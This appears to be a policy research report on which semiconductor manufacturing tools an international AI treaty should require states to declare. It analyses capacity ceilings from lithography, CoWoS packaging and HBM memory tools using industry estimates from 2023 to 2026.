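# Which chipmaking tools an AI agreement should have states declare

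## How a count of tools limits the number of AI chips

An AI chip is a packaged processor for AI work. It joins one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data close by. Chip factories, or fabs, build these parts on thin silicon disks called wafers, using machines that print, etch and coat the wafers. Chips and the machines that make them interest people who want rules on AI, because outsiders can find and count hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Some proposed agreements would therefore track AI chips or limit how many the world makes. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a council cap yearly output.

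AI chips are hard to track, partly because a box of them fits in the back of a car. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts that tie 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a known corporate owner. The other 4.5 million belong to owners in China, smaller firms or owners whom researchers could not identify. Satellites may also miss a data centre with fewer than about 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100.

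Chipmaking machines are few by comparison. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography (printing circuit patterns onto wafers with light), sold 300 new and 27 used lithography systems in 2025 (ASML 2026). The machines are also large and cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million each, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS. They last a long time. *Article VI*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, gives this as the reason for stricter rules on machines than on chips, since a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can make new chips for many.

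In arms control, a declaration is a state's own report of what it holds and where, which inspectors then check. Non-nuclear states make such reports about their nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, outlines an AI version in which states report their cutting-edge AI chips and "the machines that make them", with locations, specifications and serial identifiers. He notes that a state could cheat by declaring its machines honestly but under-reporting what they make, or by hiding extra machines inside a declared fab.

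A count of a fab's machines helps against under-reporting because the fab can't make more chips than those machines allow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors use the number of lithography machines, or the fab's floor area, to estimate the most a fab could produce. Whether lithography machines are the right ones to count depends on the other steps in making a chip. A count also doesn't help with hidden machines, and Baker found that nuclear inspections built around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

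### One chip from wafer to package

Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, pairs two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. The processor dies begin on a logic wafer, most likely at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Deposition tools lay a thin film over the wafer. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive coating on top, and a scanner projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto it. A developing machine washes away part of the coating, and etch tools cut the pattern into the film underneath. Other machines polish, clean and measure the wafer, and the cycle repeats. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) gives 20 to 30 cycles as normal, and the most advanced chips now take more.

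EUV scanners, which only ASML makes, print a chip's finest layers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Immersion DUV scanners shine 193 nm light through a film of water and print the coarser layers. They can also print the finest layers if the fab adds extra steps.

The memory, HBM, is made separately by three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), whose DRAM wafers go through the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etch. Memory makers have also begun to use EUV, and in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 the chief executive highlights their growing use of the scanners. HBM then goes through steps that ordinary memory skips. Etchers bore holes through the silicon, plating tools fill the holes with copper, grinders thin the wafers, and bonders stack the dies so that the copper columns connect them.

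Packaging combines logic and memory. In its CoWoS packaging process, TSMC uses a further round of lithography, deposition and etch to make the interposer, a piece of silicon that carries wiring. Bonders place the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer, and testers check the result. This lithography is much coarser than the lithography that prints transistors, and in 2025 ASML shipped its first scanner designed for advanced packaging. If a treaty required states to declare "lithography machines" without specifying the type, that scanner would be counted together with EUV scanners.

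Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that logic dies are made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. A chip that ships in December therefore used scanner time in late summer and bonder time in the autumn.

### The ceiling from one class of machine

A tool class is a group of machines that do the same kind of step, such as EUV scanners or plasma etchers. The number of chips that class *i* can support in a given period is

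Q_i = N_i × r_i × u_i × h / s_i

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value, EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| N_i | machines in the class | 1 |
| r_i | wafers per hour for each machine | 160 |
| u_i | share of the time a machine is working | 0.8 |
| h | hours in the period | 720 (30 days) |
| s_i | passes through the class for each good chip | 0.96 |

Suppose each logic wafer needs 24 EUV exposures and yields 25 working chips. The last term, s_i, is then 24/25, or 0.96 passes per chip, and one scanner allows 160 × 0.8 × 720 / 0.96 = 96,000 chips a month. The 160 wafers an hour is ASML's figure for an earlier EUV model, and the other inputs are assumptions. If the memory maker also uses EUV, its exposures add to s_i and lower the limit. The formula also works for bonders and testers, with dies or finished packages in place of wafers.

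Every chip needs every class of tool on its production route, the complete way of making it from wafers to package. Total output in a steady flow is therefore the smallest of the Q_i, and the class with that Q_i is the binding constraint.

A count of machines gives only N_i, and the other terms can change. If the single scanner in the example were ASML's NXE:3800E, which processes 230 wafers an hour, the ceiling would rise to 138,000 chips. A fab may also be able to raise its output without a new machine. ASML's *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes part of the company's 2025 growth in service revenue to upgrades of EUV scanners already in the field and to heavier use of tools by some customers. Upgrades raise r_i and heavier use can raise u_i, but neither changes N_i.

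Rated speed is also open to dispute. In an older piece, SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, accused ASML of overstating throughput by misrepresenting the dose of light that each wafer receives; a higher dose takes longer. For a treaty, overstating throughput is an error on the safe side, since a ceiling on chip output has to hold even if the fab does everything well. The safest ceiling uses the fastest plausible rate and the best plausible yield, which also makes it the loosest.

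Even the tool count N_i needs a definition for etch and deposition tools, because many of them are cluster tools, in which several processing chambers share one frame and a wafer-handling robot. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) describes how these tools can process wafers in parallel to raise throughput. Two fabs that each declare ten etchers could therefore differ severalfold in capacity, so a useful declaration would list chambers.

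The number of chips a set of tools can make also depends on the chip's design. A package with one large processor die needs about half the logic exposures of a package with two. Testing time reportedly differs even more between designs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a claim that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the previous generation, and that its successor Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If that is right, a given set of testers can test only a quarter to a third as many Blackwell chips as Hopper chips in the same time.

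### Why a scanner count alone can mislead

This example combines three classes of tool, again with invented figures. The scanners allow 100,000 chips a month (the 96,000 above, rounded up), the packaging tools 60,000 and the memory tools 40,000. Output is therefore 40,000, the lowest of the three limits. An inspector who knew only the number of scanners would put the maximum at 100,000, which is 2.5 times the true figure. Adding scanners would not raise output. Adding 50% more memory tools would raise it to 60,000, at which point packaging would become the limit.

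Slack is the gap between the output a declared tool count would permit and actual output. In this example, all of the slack exists because the state owns more scanner capacity than its memory and packaging lines can match.

Sharing is a separate cause of the gap, because scanners that print AI chips also print processors for phones and PCs. If those other products take 70% of the scanner time, the rest is enough for only 30,000 AI chips a month, and the memory and packaging lines stand partly idle. Output is then 70,000 chips a month below what the scanner count would allow, with 10,000 of that due to sharing and 60,000 due to mismatch. The difference matters for the risk of a sudden breach, because the state can recover the 10,000 by reassigning scanner time, without buying anything. On Epoch AI's timings, the extra chips would start to ship about 16 weeks later. To make the other 60,000,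 the state would have to install more memory and packaging tools.

AI chips share much of the industry's tool capacity with other products, but the amount of sharing differs between production steps. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Apple competes with them for logic wafers. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that Apple's chief executive said TSMC's Arizona site alone would make more than 100 million advanced chips for Apple products in 2026. Server processors also use some packaging capacity.

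### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People in the industry mostly use "bottleneck" for whatever is short on the market this year. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By September several things were short at once. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) listed TSMC's two most advanced logic processes and its packaging, with Nvidia and Apple still taking most of these resources.

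That is consistent with a formula in which one class sets the total, because the formula describes one product and the market contains many. A phone processor needs a 3 nm wafer and no HBM, so Apple can be short of logic wafers while memory or packaging limits the production of AI chips. Companies also plan expansions in step with one another, which keeps the ceilings closer together. A shortage is good evidence that customers want more than suppliers can deliver at the going price, but weak evidence about which machine would limit a government's AI chip production if it no longer cared about making phones.

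That government's limit is the physical cap, the smallest Q_i when every shared tool works on AI chips. This is the meaning that matters for a treaty ceiling, and it is the hardest to measure. The 12% share suggests that a state controlling all advanced logic capacity could divert much more of it to AI chips. But Epoch AI measures supply in wafers and dollars, not by machine. Its estimates therefore show which stage of production is short of capacity, but not whether bonders, etchers or testers cause the shortage.

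Lists for treaties and export controls tend to follow a third meaning, which is about what is practical to count or withhold. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, called EUV and immersion scanners "chokepoints" because China could get them only from the United States and its allies. The American controls of October 2022 covered 11 types of equipment with no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also start from inputs that few firms make and others cannot easily copy. These are sensible grounds for choosing machines to watch, since an inspector can compare a state's declaration with a few suppliers' sales records. But they don't show that the same machines limit output, since scanners could be the easiest class to count and still have the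 most spare capacity.

### Tightness, coverage and lag

Three tests bring these meanings together, and they apply to any class that an agreement might list.

Tightness is how little slack a class of tools leaves, and a simple measure of it is actual output divided by the output that the declared count would permit. With 40,000 chips made, memory tools score 1, packaging tools 0.67 and scanners 0.4. If a class also serves phones and PCs, its score is lower than the mismatch in capacity alone would make it. A second calculation, which assumes that all shared capacity is diverted to AI, is a better guide to how many chips a state could make in a breach.

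A class of tools has full coverage if no production route avoids it. EUV scanners meet this test only if every advanced chip needs them. Koopmanschap and Barten count the single EUV supplier among the reasons that monitoring is feasible, but AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers led by SMIC have been using older immersion scanners to make advanced chips. A declaration limited to EUV would record no machines at those chipmakers. Coverage also depends on wording. A list has to describe the production step, because "CoWoS tools" would leave out a rival's packaging line that does the same job under another name.

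Lag is how fast the capacity of a class of tools can grow between two reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors go to a fab to check that it has "the manufacturing capacity claimed", but they would learn only its capacity on the day they visited.

A class of tools that gives a tight limit on chip output can be worse than one that gives a loose limit, if the number of tools in the tight class can grow quickly. If the state in the 40,000-chip example doubles its memory tools a month after its yearly declaration, its output rises to 60,000 chips, where packaging becomes the limit. The declared memory tools still imply a maximum of 40,000, which is now false, but the looser limit of 100,000 implied by its scanners still holds.

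The industry plans to expand packaging on close to that scale. Tom's Hardware cites estimates of more than 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month for TSMC in 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. It also reports that equipment delivery times have grown from three to six months to as long as eight, so even a slow order can arrive within a yearly reporting cycle. Scanners take longer to have an effect. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, more than a year passes between the delivery of a scanner for a new production line and the arrival of its chips in shops. Adding a scanner to a line that already runs could increase output sooner, and upgrading the speed of a scanner already on the list could do so even sooner.

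## CoWoS packaging from 2023 to 2026

Packaging first limited AI chip production on a large scale in 2023. Demand for CoWoS grew by almost 50% early that year because of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, according to a note by market researcher TrendForce that TechPowerUp reposted. TSMC has been adding capacity quickly since. For part of this period, a count of packaging tools would have given a close estimate of actual output, but it would have gone out of date within months, and the machines are hard to define.

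### From interposer to finished package

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, the order in which the parts are joined. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the wafer is silicon and will become interposers. Etchers bore deep, narrow holes into it, deposition tools line the holes, and plating tools fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry power and signals through the interposer. Scanners then print layers of wiring on top to connect the processor with its memory. A scanner can print at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure (the reticle limit), so the fab has to stitch neighbouring exposures together to make a larger interposer. According to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*, most interposers fit only one processor design.

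Bonders place the logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, so that tiny solder bumps meet the wiring. An oven melts the solder. Dispensers run a liquid resin called underfill into the gap beneath the dies, where it hardens and keeps the joints from cracking as the chip heats and cools. Grinders thin the wafer from the back until the copper vias show, plating tools add larger solder bumps there, and saws cut the wafer into pieces. More bonders mount each piece on an organic substrate, a small layered circuit board that spreads the connections out to the spacing a server board needs. Testers send signals through the finished package to find faults.

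| Step | Main machines | Where else the same types work |
|---|---|---|
| Vias | deep silicon etchers, copper plating tools, polishers | HBM, sensors |
| Interposer wiring | older scanners, deposition and etch tools | ordinary chip fabs |
| Placing and joining dies | flip-chip bonders, ovens | server and PC processors |
| Underfill | resin dispensers, curing ovens | most high-end packages |
| Thinning and back-side bumps | grinders, plating tools, saws | HBM, camera sensors |
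| Mounting on the substrate | bonders, ovens | server and PC processors |
| Test | electrical testers, handlers | nearly all chips |

Almost none of these machines are used only for CoWoS. A list of "advanced" lithography would miss the older scanners that print the interposer's wiring, while listing all lithography would include the scanners in every mature fab in the country. Bonders come closest to being specific to packaging. A treaty could set a threshold for how accurately a bonder places a die, but many bonders that assemble server processors would also meet it.

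Different versions of CoWoS also need different tools. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges inside a moulded layer replace the single large interposer of CoWoS-S. A plant that makes CoWoS-L needs less interposer silicon and more moulding. In mid-2025, unsold CoWoS-S stock was building up while CoWoS-L remained in short supply, so spare CoWoS-S capacity did not quickly ease the CoWoS-L shortage.

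### How Epoch AI measured the shortage

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI had to estimate both capacity and use. For capacity, it took analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumed a steady rise between them. For use, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from estimated quarterly sales of AI chips by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and moves each chip back about eight weeks to the time when it entered the packaging line. Epoch AI then adds chips that the companies had made but not sold, including those that export controls kept off the market. It converts chips into wafers with the formula

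CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

If 15 packages fit on a wafer and 97% of them work, for example, a million chips use about 69,000 wafers. Dividing the four companies' wafers by TSMC's capacity gives these shares:

| Quarter | Share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity | Capacity divided by use |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 1.02 |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 1.01 |
| Q2 2025 | 83% | 1.20 |
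| Q3 2025 | 86% | 1.16 |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 1.19 |

In 2024 the same four companies took only about two-thirds of the world's HBM and 7% of its advanced logic wafers. Packaging had the least capacity left. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the major bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025, with memory replacing it during 2025.

The quarterly shares are imprecise. Epoch AI ran its model many times with different plausible inputs, and for the first quarter of 2025 a meaningful number of runs had the four companies using more capacity than TSMC owned. The estimate for the whole of 2025, about 87%, is more reliable. Outside estimates mostly agree with the inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is larger for Google's chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, while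 JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, which supplies Google, though that figure may include other customers' chips. Using the higher number would add about two percentage points to the 87%.

The 87% is compatible with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the four companies took over 90% of CoWoS supply in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the dates. For the higher figure, Epoch AI compared chips shipped in 2025 with the capacity available about eight weeks earlier, a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The 87% uses the calendar year, and its wafer counts imply a supply of roughly 640,000. The earlier window contains less capacity because capacity was rising all year. Dividing the four companies' calendar-year use (about 557,000 wafers) by the smaller supply gives a share of 89% to 96%. The two methods also treat unsold stock differently, so the results can't match exactly.

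### What an 80–85% share means for slack

The four companies' 80–85% share of CoWoS capacity means that total capacity was about 1.2 times what they used. If a government had seized the rest at the end of 2025 and used it all for their chips, output of those chips could have risen by about a fifth. In advanced logic, where the four companies took 10–12% of capacity, the total was eight to ten times what they used.

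The real slack in packaging may be smaller than 1.2. Epoch AI warns that the remaining 15–20% includes other companies' chips and errors in the model, so it doesn't measure idle lines. Some of those companies also make AI chips, and their packages already count towards a national total. Goldman Sachs's forecasts imply a margin of only 6–7%. It expects TSMC to ship 1.197 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 from a capacity of 1.275 million, according to UDN's *台積電啟動「軍備競賽」！高盛全面上調獲利、毛利率、資本支出*, a Taiwanese news report.

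Epoch AI's *FAQ* counts only wafers that TSMC packages, so including other packaging companies raises the figure. In 2024 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology outlet with a research arm, forecast that two rivals, Amkor and ASE, would together reach 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, compared with more than 65,000 at TSMC. Adding their capacity to the total would cut the four companies' share to about two-thirds and raise the slack to about 1.5. An inspector who wanted a ceiling for a whole country would need the larger total.

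All of these figures are analysts' reports of working capacity. A ceiling calculated from a list of tools would be higher, but working out how much higher would require TSMC's own tool counts.

Larger packages also mean fewer chips per wafer. TSMC now mass-produces packages with interposers of 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer fits at most 14, 8 and 5 interposers of those sizes, and some of that area is lost at the round edge. A plant set up for the largest packages could therefore make more than twice as many chips if it went back to 5.5 reticles, although each chip would have less computing power. A treaty that caps the number of chips would need to specify the package size its packaging ceiling assumes.

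### Testers and substrates

Epoch AI's data cover the packaging line only as a whole. By 2026, reported shortages within the line were no longer limited to interposers and bonding.

The argument that testers limit output rests on test time. If the reported times are right, Rubin takes up to about twice as long to test as Blackwell. A company that doubled its output of packages while moving from Blackwell to Rubin would then need up to about four times as many tester-hours. Tom's Hardware calls testing "another bottleneck" for this reason. But testers may not limit output, because companies may have bought enough of them in advance. A government in a hurry could also shorten the tests and accept more faulty chips, but it could not shorten bonding in the same way. Testers are therefore a poor basis for a ceiling, even if they are the scarcest machine in a given year.

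According to Wu (2026), *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, the substrate shortage has moved from materials to the machines that make substrates. Larger packages would have this effect, because a bigger substrate takes up more of a plant's time. TSMC expects its 9.5-reticle interposer to need a substrate of 120 by 150 mm. Substrates usually come from separate suppliers, so a declaration that covers only packaging plants would leave out the substrate-making machines.

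Bonders show little sign of being the main bottleneck. A TSMC executive told a forum in August 2026 that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled each year for three years. "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close," he said, according to TrendForce. This does not settle which machine limits output most, but it is a reason to doubt that a list of bonders alone would track output in 2026 as well as it might have in 2024.

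### How fast packaging capacity grows

Tom's Hardware cites CoWoS capacities of 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and 227,000 for 2027. These are Goldman Sachs forecasts, not targets announced by TSMC. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) traces them to yearly capacities of 1.275 million and 2.73 million wafers, which Goldman's readers divided by 12. UDN adds that the yearly totals include WMCM, another TSMC process for joining several dies in one package, so the figures for CoWoS alone must be somewhat lower.

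Estimates that exclude WMCM show slower growth. Le Comptoir du Hardware also cites analysts who expect more than 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. Chen (2026) relays a similar 2027 figure in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. On these estimates, capacity would grow by about half in a year, compared with more than double on Goldman's numbers. Either way, it would outgrow a margin of 1.2 before the next yearly report. Growth since 2023 has been faster than the estimates without WMCM imply. The year-end figures that Epoch AI uses rise from about 14,500 wafers a month in 2023 to 37,500 in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, taking the middle of each range.

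Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated CoWoS capacity. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported an estimate of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and in mid-2025 DIGITIMES estimated 88,000. By June 2026, TrendForce (2026) was reporting an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. TSMC's planned growth rate also rose. In 2024 it planned growth above 60% a year until at least 2026, according to AnandTech, and in May 2026 TrendForce reported a rate above 80% a year for 2022 to 2027. At 80%, capacity grows about 19-fold in five years. An agreement that based a packaging ceiling on forecasts instead of fresh counts would have been off by a third or more.

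TSMC can expand CoWoS capacity quickly partly because packaging needs cheaper buildings and tools than leading-edge logic does. It bought one of its packaging plants, in Tainan, from the display maker Innolux. It can also convert existing lines. TMTPost (2026) reported in January that TSMC would switch a line in Chiayi from SoIC, which stacks dies directly on top of each other, to CoWoS. A state that had declared the line as SoIC would gain CoWoS capacity without buying a complete new set of machines.

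New machines take longer, at least seven to nine months according to Chen and eight according to Tom's Hardware. Waits of that length are short enough to fit between two yearly declarations. Chen also reports that equipment makers fear a price war over TSMC's orders, which implies that several companies can supply the same kinds of tool. An inspector would therefore have to check sales records from several companies, whereas ASML is the only seller of EUV scanners.

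A lack of money does not seem to be limiting CoWoS expansion. Nvidia, the largest buyer of packaging, is providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS capacity outside TSMC, at ASE's packaging company SPIL, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The claim comes from one unnamed executive. Nvidia did not respond to it, and ASE said it does not comment on rumours about its customers.

Quarterly reporting would help. On the estimates above, capacity would grow by roughly 11–21% between reports, about as large as the slack that Epoch AI's shares imply. A treaty could also require states to report tool orders when they place them, which would give inspectors at least seven months' warning.

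### Packaging outside TSMC

Some customers already package AI chips elsewhere or plan to. Intel's EMIB sets a small silicon bridge into the substrate where two dies meet, so it doesn't need a full-size interposer. Intel says the latest version, EMIB-T, already supports packages of more than six reticles and will pass 12 by 2028, which is close to TSMC's plans. SPIL, part of ASE, has its own process, FOEB, and SemiMedia lists it with EMIB among the methods drawing customers who can't get enough CoWoS. Another ASE process, FoCoS, mostly serves server processors and network chips. One forecast in UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* puts FoCoS capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from an earlier 30,000. If ASE could convert those lines to AI chips, they would add about a quarter to TSMC's expected capacity.

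Panel-level packaging replaces round wafers with large rectangular panels, which waste less material at the edges. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, is developing the method with AMD and Broadcom and plans a $400 million venture with Broadcom in Singapore that could begin production in 2028. TSMC built a pilot line for its own version, CoPoS, in 2026. Panels need handling equipment built for their shape, so a declaration that listed "tools for 300 mm packaging wafers" would miss this capacity just as it became important.

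A contract that GlobalFoundries signed with TSMC in October 2026 splits the CoWoS process between companies and countries. GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers at its fab in Malta, New York, for an initial five years, ramping up volume production from the first half of 2028 (GlobalFoundries, 2026). CNA puts the contract's value at $2 billion. The companies have not disclosed how many interposers the plant will make. GlobalFoundries will not bond dies, mount them on substrates or test them. The United States would therefore declare the etchers and plating tools that make and fill the vias, while Taiwan would declare most of the bonders that attach dies to the interposers. Amkor's American plant for the later steps is due in 2028 and TSMC's in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*. Until then, neither country's list would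 describe a complete packaging line for these chips, and an inspector in Taiwan who estimated maximum packaging output from interposer tools alone would get too low a figure.

A broader definition would close most of these gaps. Practically every chip with HBM uses some form of interposer or bridge, according to The Register, as cited by The Vanguard USA. A treaty could cover any line that joins logic dies to HBM through an interposer or bridge, along with the plants that supply those parts. The same wording would cover Huawei's packaging in China. However, the list would be longer and less uniform, because each method uses a different mix of machines, and an inspector would have to work out a separate ceiling for each method.

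A count of packaging tools would have set a tight upper limit on chip output in late 2024, when TSMC had almost no spare capacity, and a fairly tight one through 2025. If left unrevised for a year, the count would have understated real capacity by a factor of almost two or more. A packaging declaration is therefore better suited to checking what a state can make this quarter than to limiting what it can make next year.

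## High-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027

In 2025, as TSMC's packaging lines gained a little spare capacity, AI chip designers began to run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. The maximum number of AI chips is harder to estimate from memory production than from packaging, because the three companies that make HBM also make ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. They use mostly the same machines for both and can move wafers from one product to the other. Counting every DRAM machine therefore gives a maximum several times higher than counting only the machines specific to HBM.

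### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, usually eight or twelve, on a base die that passes data between the memory and the processor. An ordinary DRAM wafer is nearly ready for cutting and packaging once its circuits are finished, but an HBM wafer still needs through-silicon vias, the same kind of copper columns that run through an interposer.

The etchers that bore the via holes alternate between a gas that cuts into the silicon and a gas that coats the walls, which keeps each hole narrow as it gets deeper. Other tools then line the holes and fill them with copper, as they do for an interposer, and polishers remove the excess. The wafer is then glued to a temporary carrier so that it doesn't break when grinders thin the silicon from about 0.8 mm to a few hundredths of a millimetre, until the copper shows at the back. Plating tools add tiny bumps, and saws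 cut out the dies.

Samsung and Micron stack the dies by heating and pressing each one onto the one below, with a film in between that softens and fills the gap. SK Hynix instead melts the joints in an oven and then fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound. Testers check the dies before stacking and the whole stack afterwards, because one bad layer ruins the rest. If each layer had a 99% chance of bonding properly, 92% of eight-high stacks and 89% of twelve-high stacks would work.

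| Step | Main machines | Do ordinary DRAM lines use them? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cells and wiring | scanners, etch and deposition tools | yes, all of them |
| Vias | deep silicon etchers, copper plating tools, polishers | polishers yes, deep etchers rarely |
| Thinning | carrier bonders, grinders | grinders yes, carrier bonders rarely |
| Stacking | stack bonders, ovens, moulding tools | moulding tools yes, stack bonders rarely |
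| Test | wafer testers, stack testers | similar testers, but stacks need extra tests |

Via etchers and stack bonders come closest to being HBM-only machines, but both have other uses. Some high-capacity server memory also uses stacked dies with vias, and TSMC needs deep silicon etchers for its interposers. A company could therefore move an etcher from interposers to HBM, and a treaty's list of "HBM etchers" would not include it.

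The base die can also come from a different factory or country. HBM4 entered volume production in 2026. Micron makes its HBM4 base dies in its own fabs, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC.

### The shift from packaging to memory in 2025

The four largest designers of AI chips took about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that their share jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising, reaching nearly all of the supply in the second half of the year. Nvidia's share alone rose from roughly 45% of world consumption at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

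The four companies' share rose partly because chips came with more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, more than double the 141 GB of its H200. The rest of the rise came from American export controls, which cut off most Chinese demand at the end of 2024. The controls would have raised the four companies' share even if those companies had bought no more HBM than before, so the jump in early 2025 overstates how much scarcer HBM became.

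The four companies spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs rose from about half in early 2024 to about two-thirds by late 2025. A shortage could explain the rising share, but so could the larger amount of memory on each chip.

For HBM, Epoch AI compared the value of what the four companies used with Micron's estimate of the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it used an estimate of factory capacity instead. A market estimate counts sales, so a share near 100% shows that other buyers got very little, but the factories may still have had spare capacity.

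In December 2025, Micron said it had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Epoch AI describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out, and mentions reports that large customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Together with the consumption estimates, this is good evidence that HBM was the scarcest component by late 2025. It is weaker evidence of how much HBM the industry could have made if it had made less of its other products.

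### How long the suppliers expect the shortage to last

Suppliers have pushed back their forecasts of when the shortage will end almost every quarter. In December 2025 Micron expected tight supply "through and beyond calendar 2026". By June 2026 it expected tight supply to last beyond 2027 and could not say when supply would catch up, according to Moo Live's machine-made transcript, *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that at the end of September Micron forecast even tighter supply in 2027 and 2028.

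SK Hynix (2026) says in its third-quarter 2026 results that it expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the company's DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung also expects shortages to persist for years.

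These companies profit from the belief that memory will stay scarce. The chief executive of the PC maker Acer accuses major suppliers of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, and he expects prices of mainstream parts to start falling in the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* (2026) contrasts his view with that of the chief executive of Team Group, which sells memory modules, who does not expect supply to meet demand before late 2028. Even Acer's chief executive expects high-end chips to remain scarce.

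Micron's customers have backed the longer forecasts by committing $32 billion to secure supply, mostly in cash deposits, according to 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Deposits are better evidence of demand than a sales forecast, but customers may also have paid them for fear of being left out. SK Hynix's claim that customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply is weaker evidence, because a buyer facing a shortage has reason to ask several suppliers for the same memory.

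Most of these forecasts are for all DRAM, including HBM. They describe a market in which makers have to choose between products, and they don't cover what a government could produce if it made that choice.

### Which machine limits HBM

Public sources do not show whether bonders, via etchers or DRAM scanners limit HBM production. When explaining supply limits to investors, Micron and SK Hynix have mostly cited buildings and the growing difficulty of each new process. Neither company has published the tool counts an outsider would need to compare how much HBM each type of tool allows. The limited evidence suggests that DRAM wafers, and the space to make them in, are more of a constraint than bonding.

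Micron has been the most explicit about needing more cleanroom space, the dust-free floor on which a fab's machines stand. In December 2025 it called additional space "necessary" to meet demand and reported that construction was taking longer around the world. Most of the increase in its planned capital spending for fiscal 2027 is for construction, mainly to speed up the building of cleanroom space for late 2028 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Micron also expects spending on construction to grow faster than spending on equipment.

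SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new fabs early, open their cleanrooms in stages, and time machine deliveries to demand, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. That plan makes sense only if a fab's building takes longer to get than its machines.

But cleanroom space can't be the whole explanation. Micron has also brought forward equipment orders, sped up installation and upgraded tools to get more from its existing fabs. These steps wouldn't help if every cleanroom were already full of machines that couldn't be improved.

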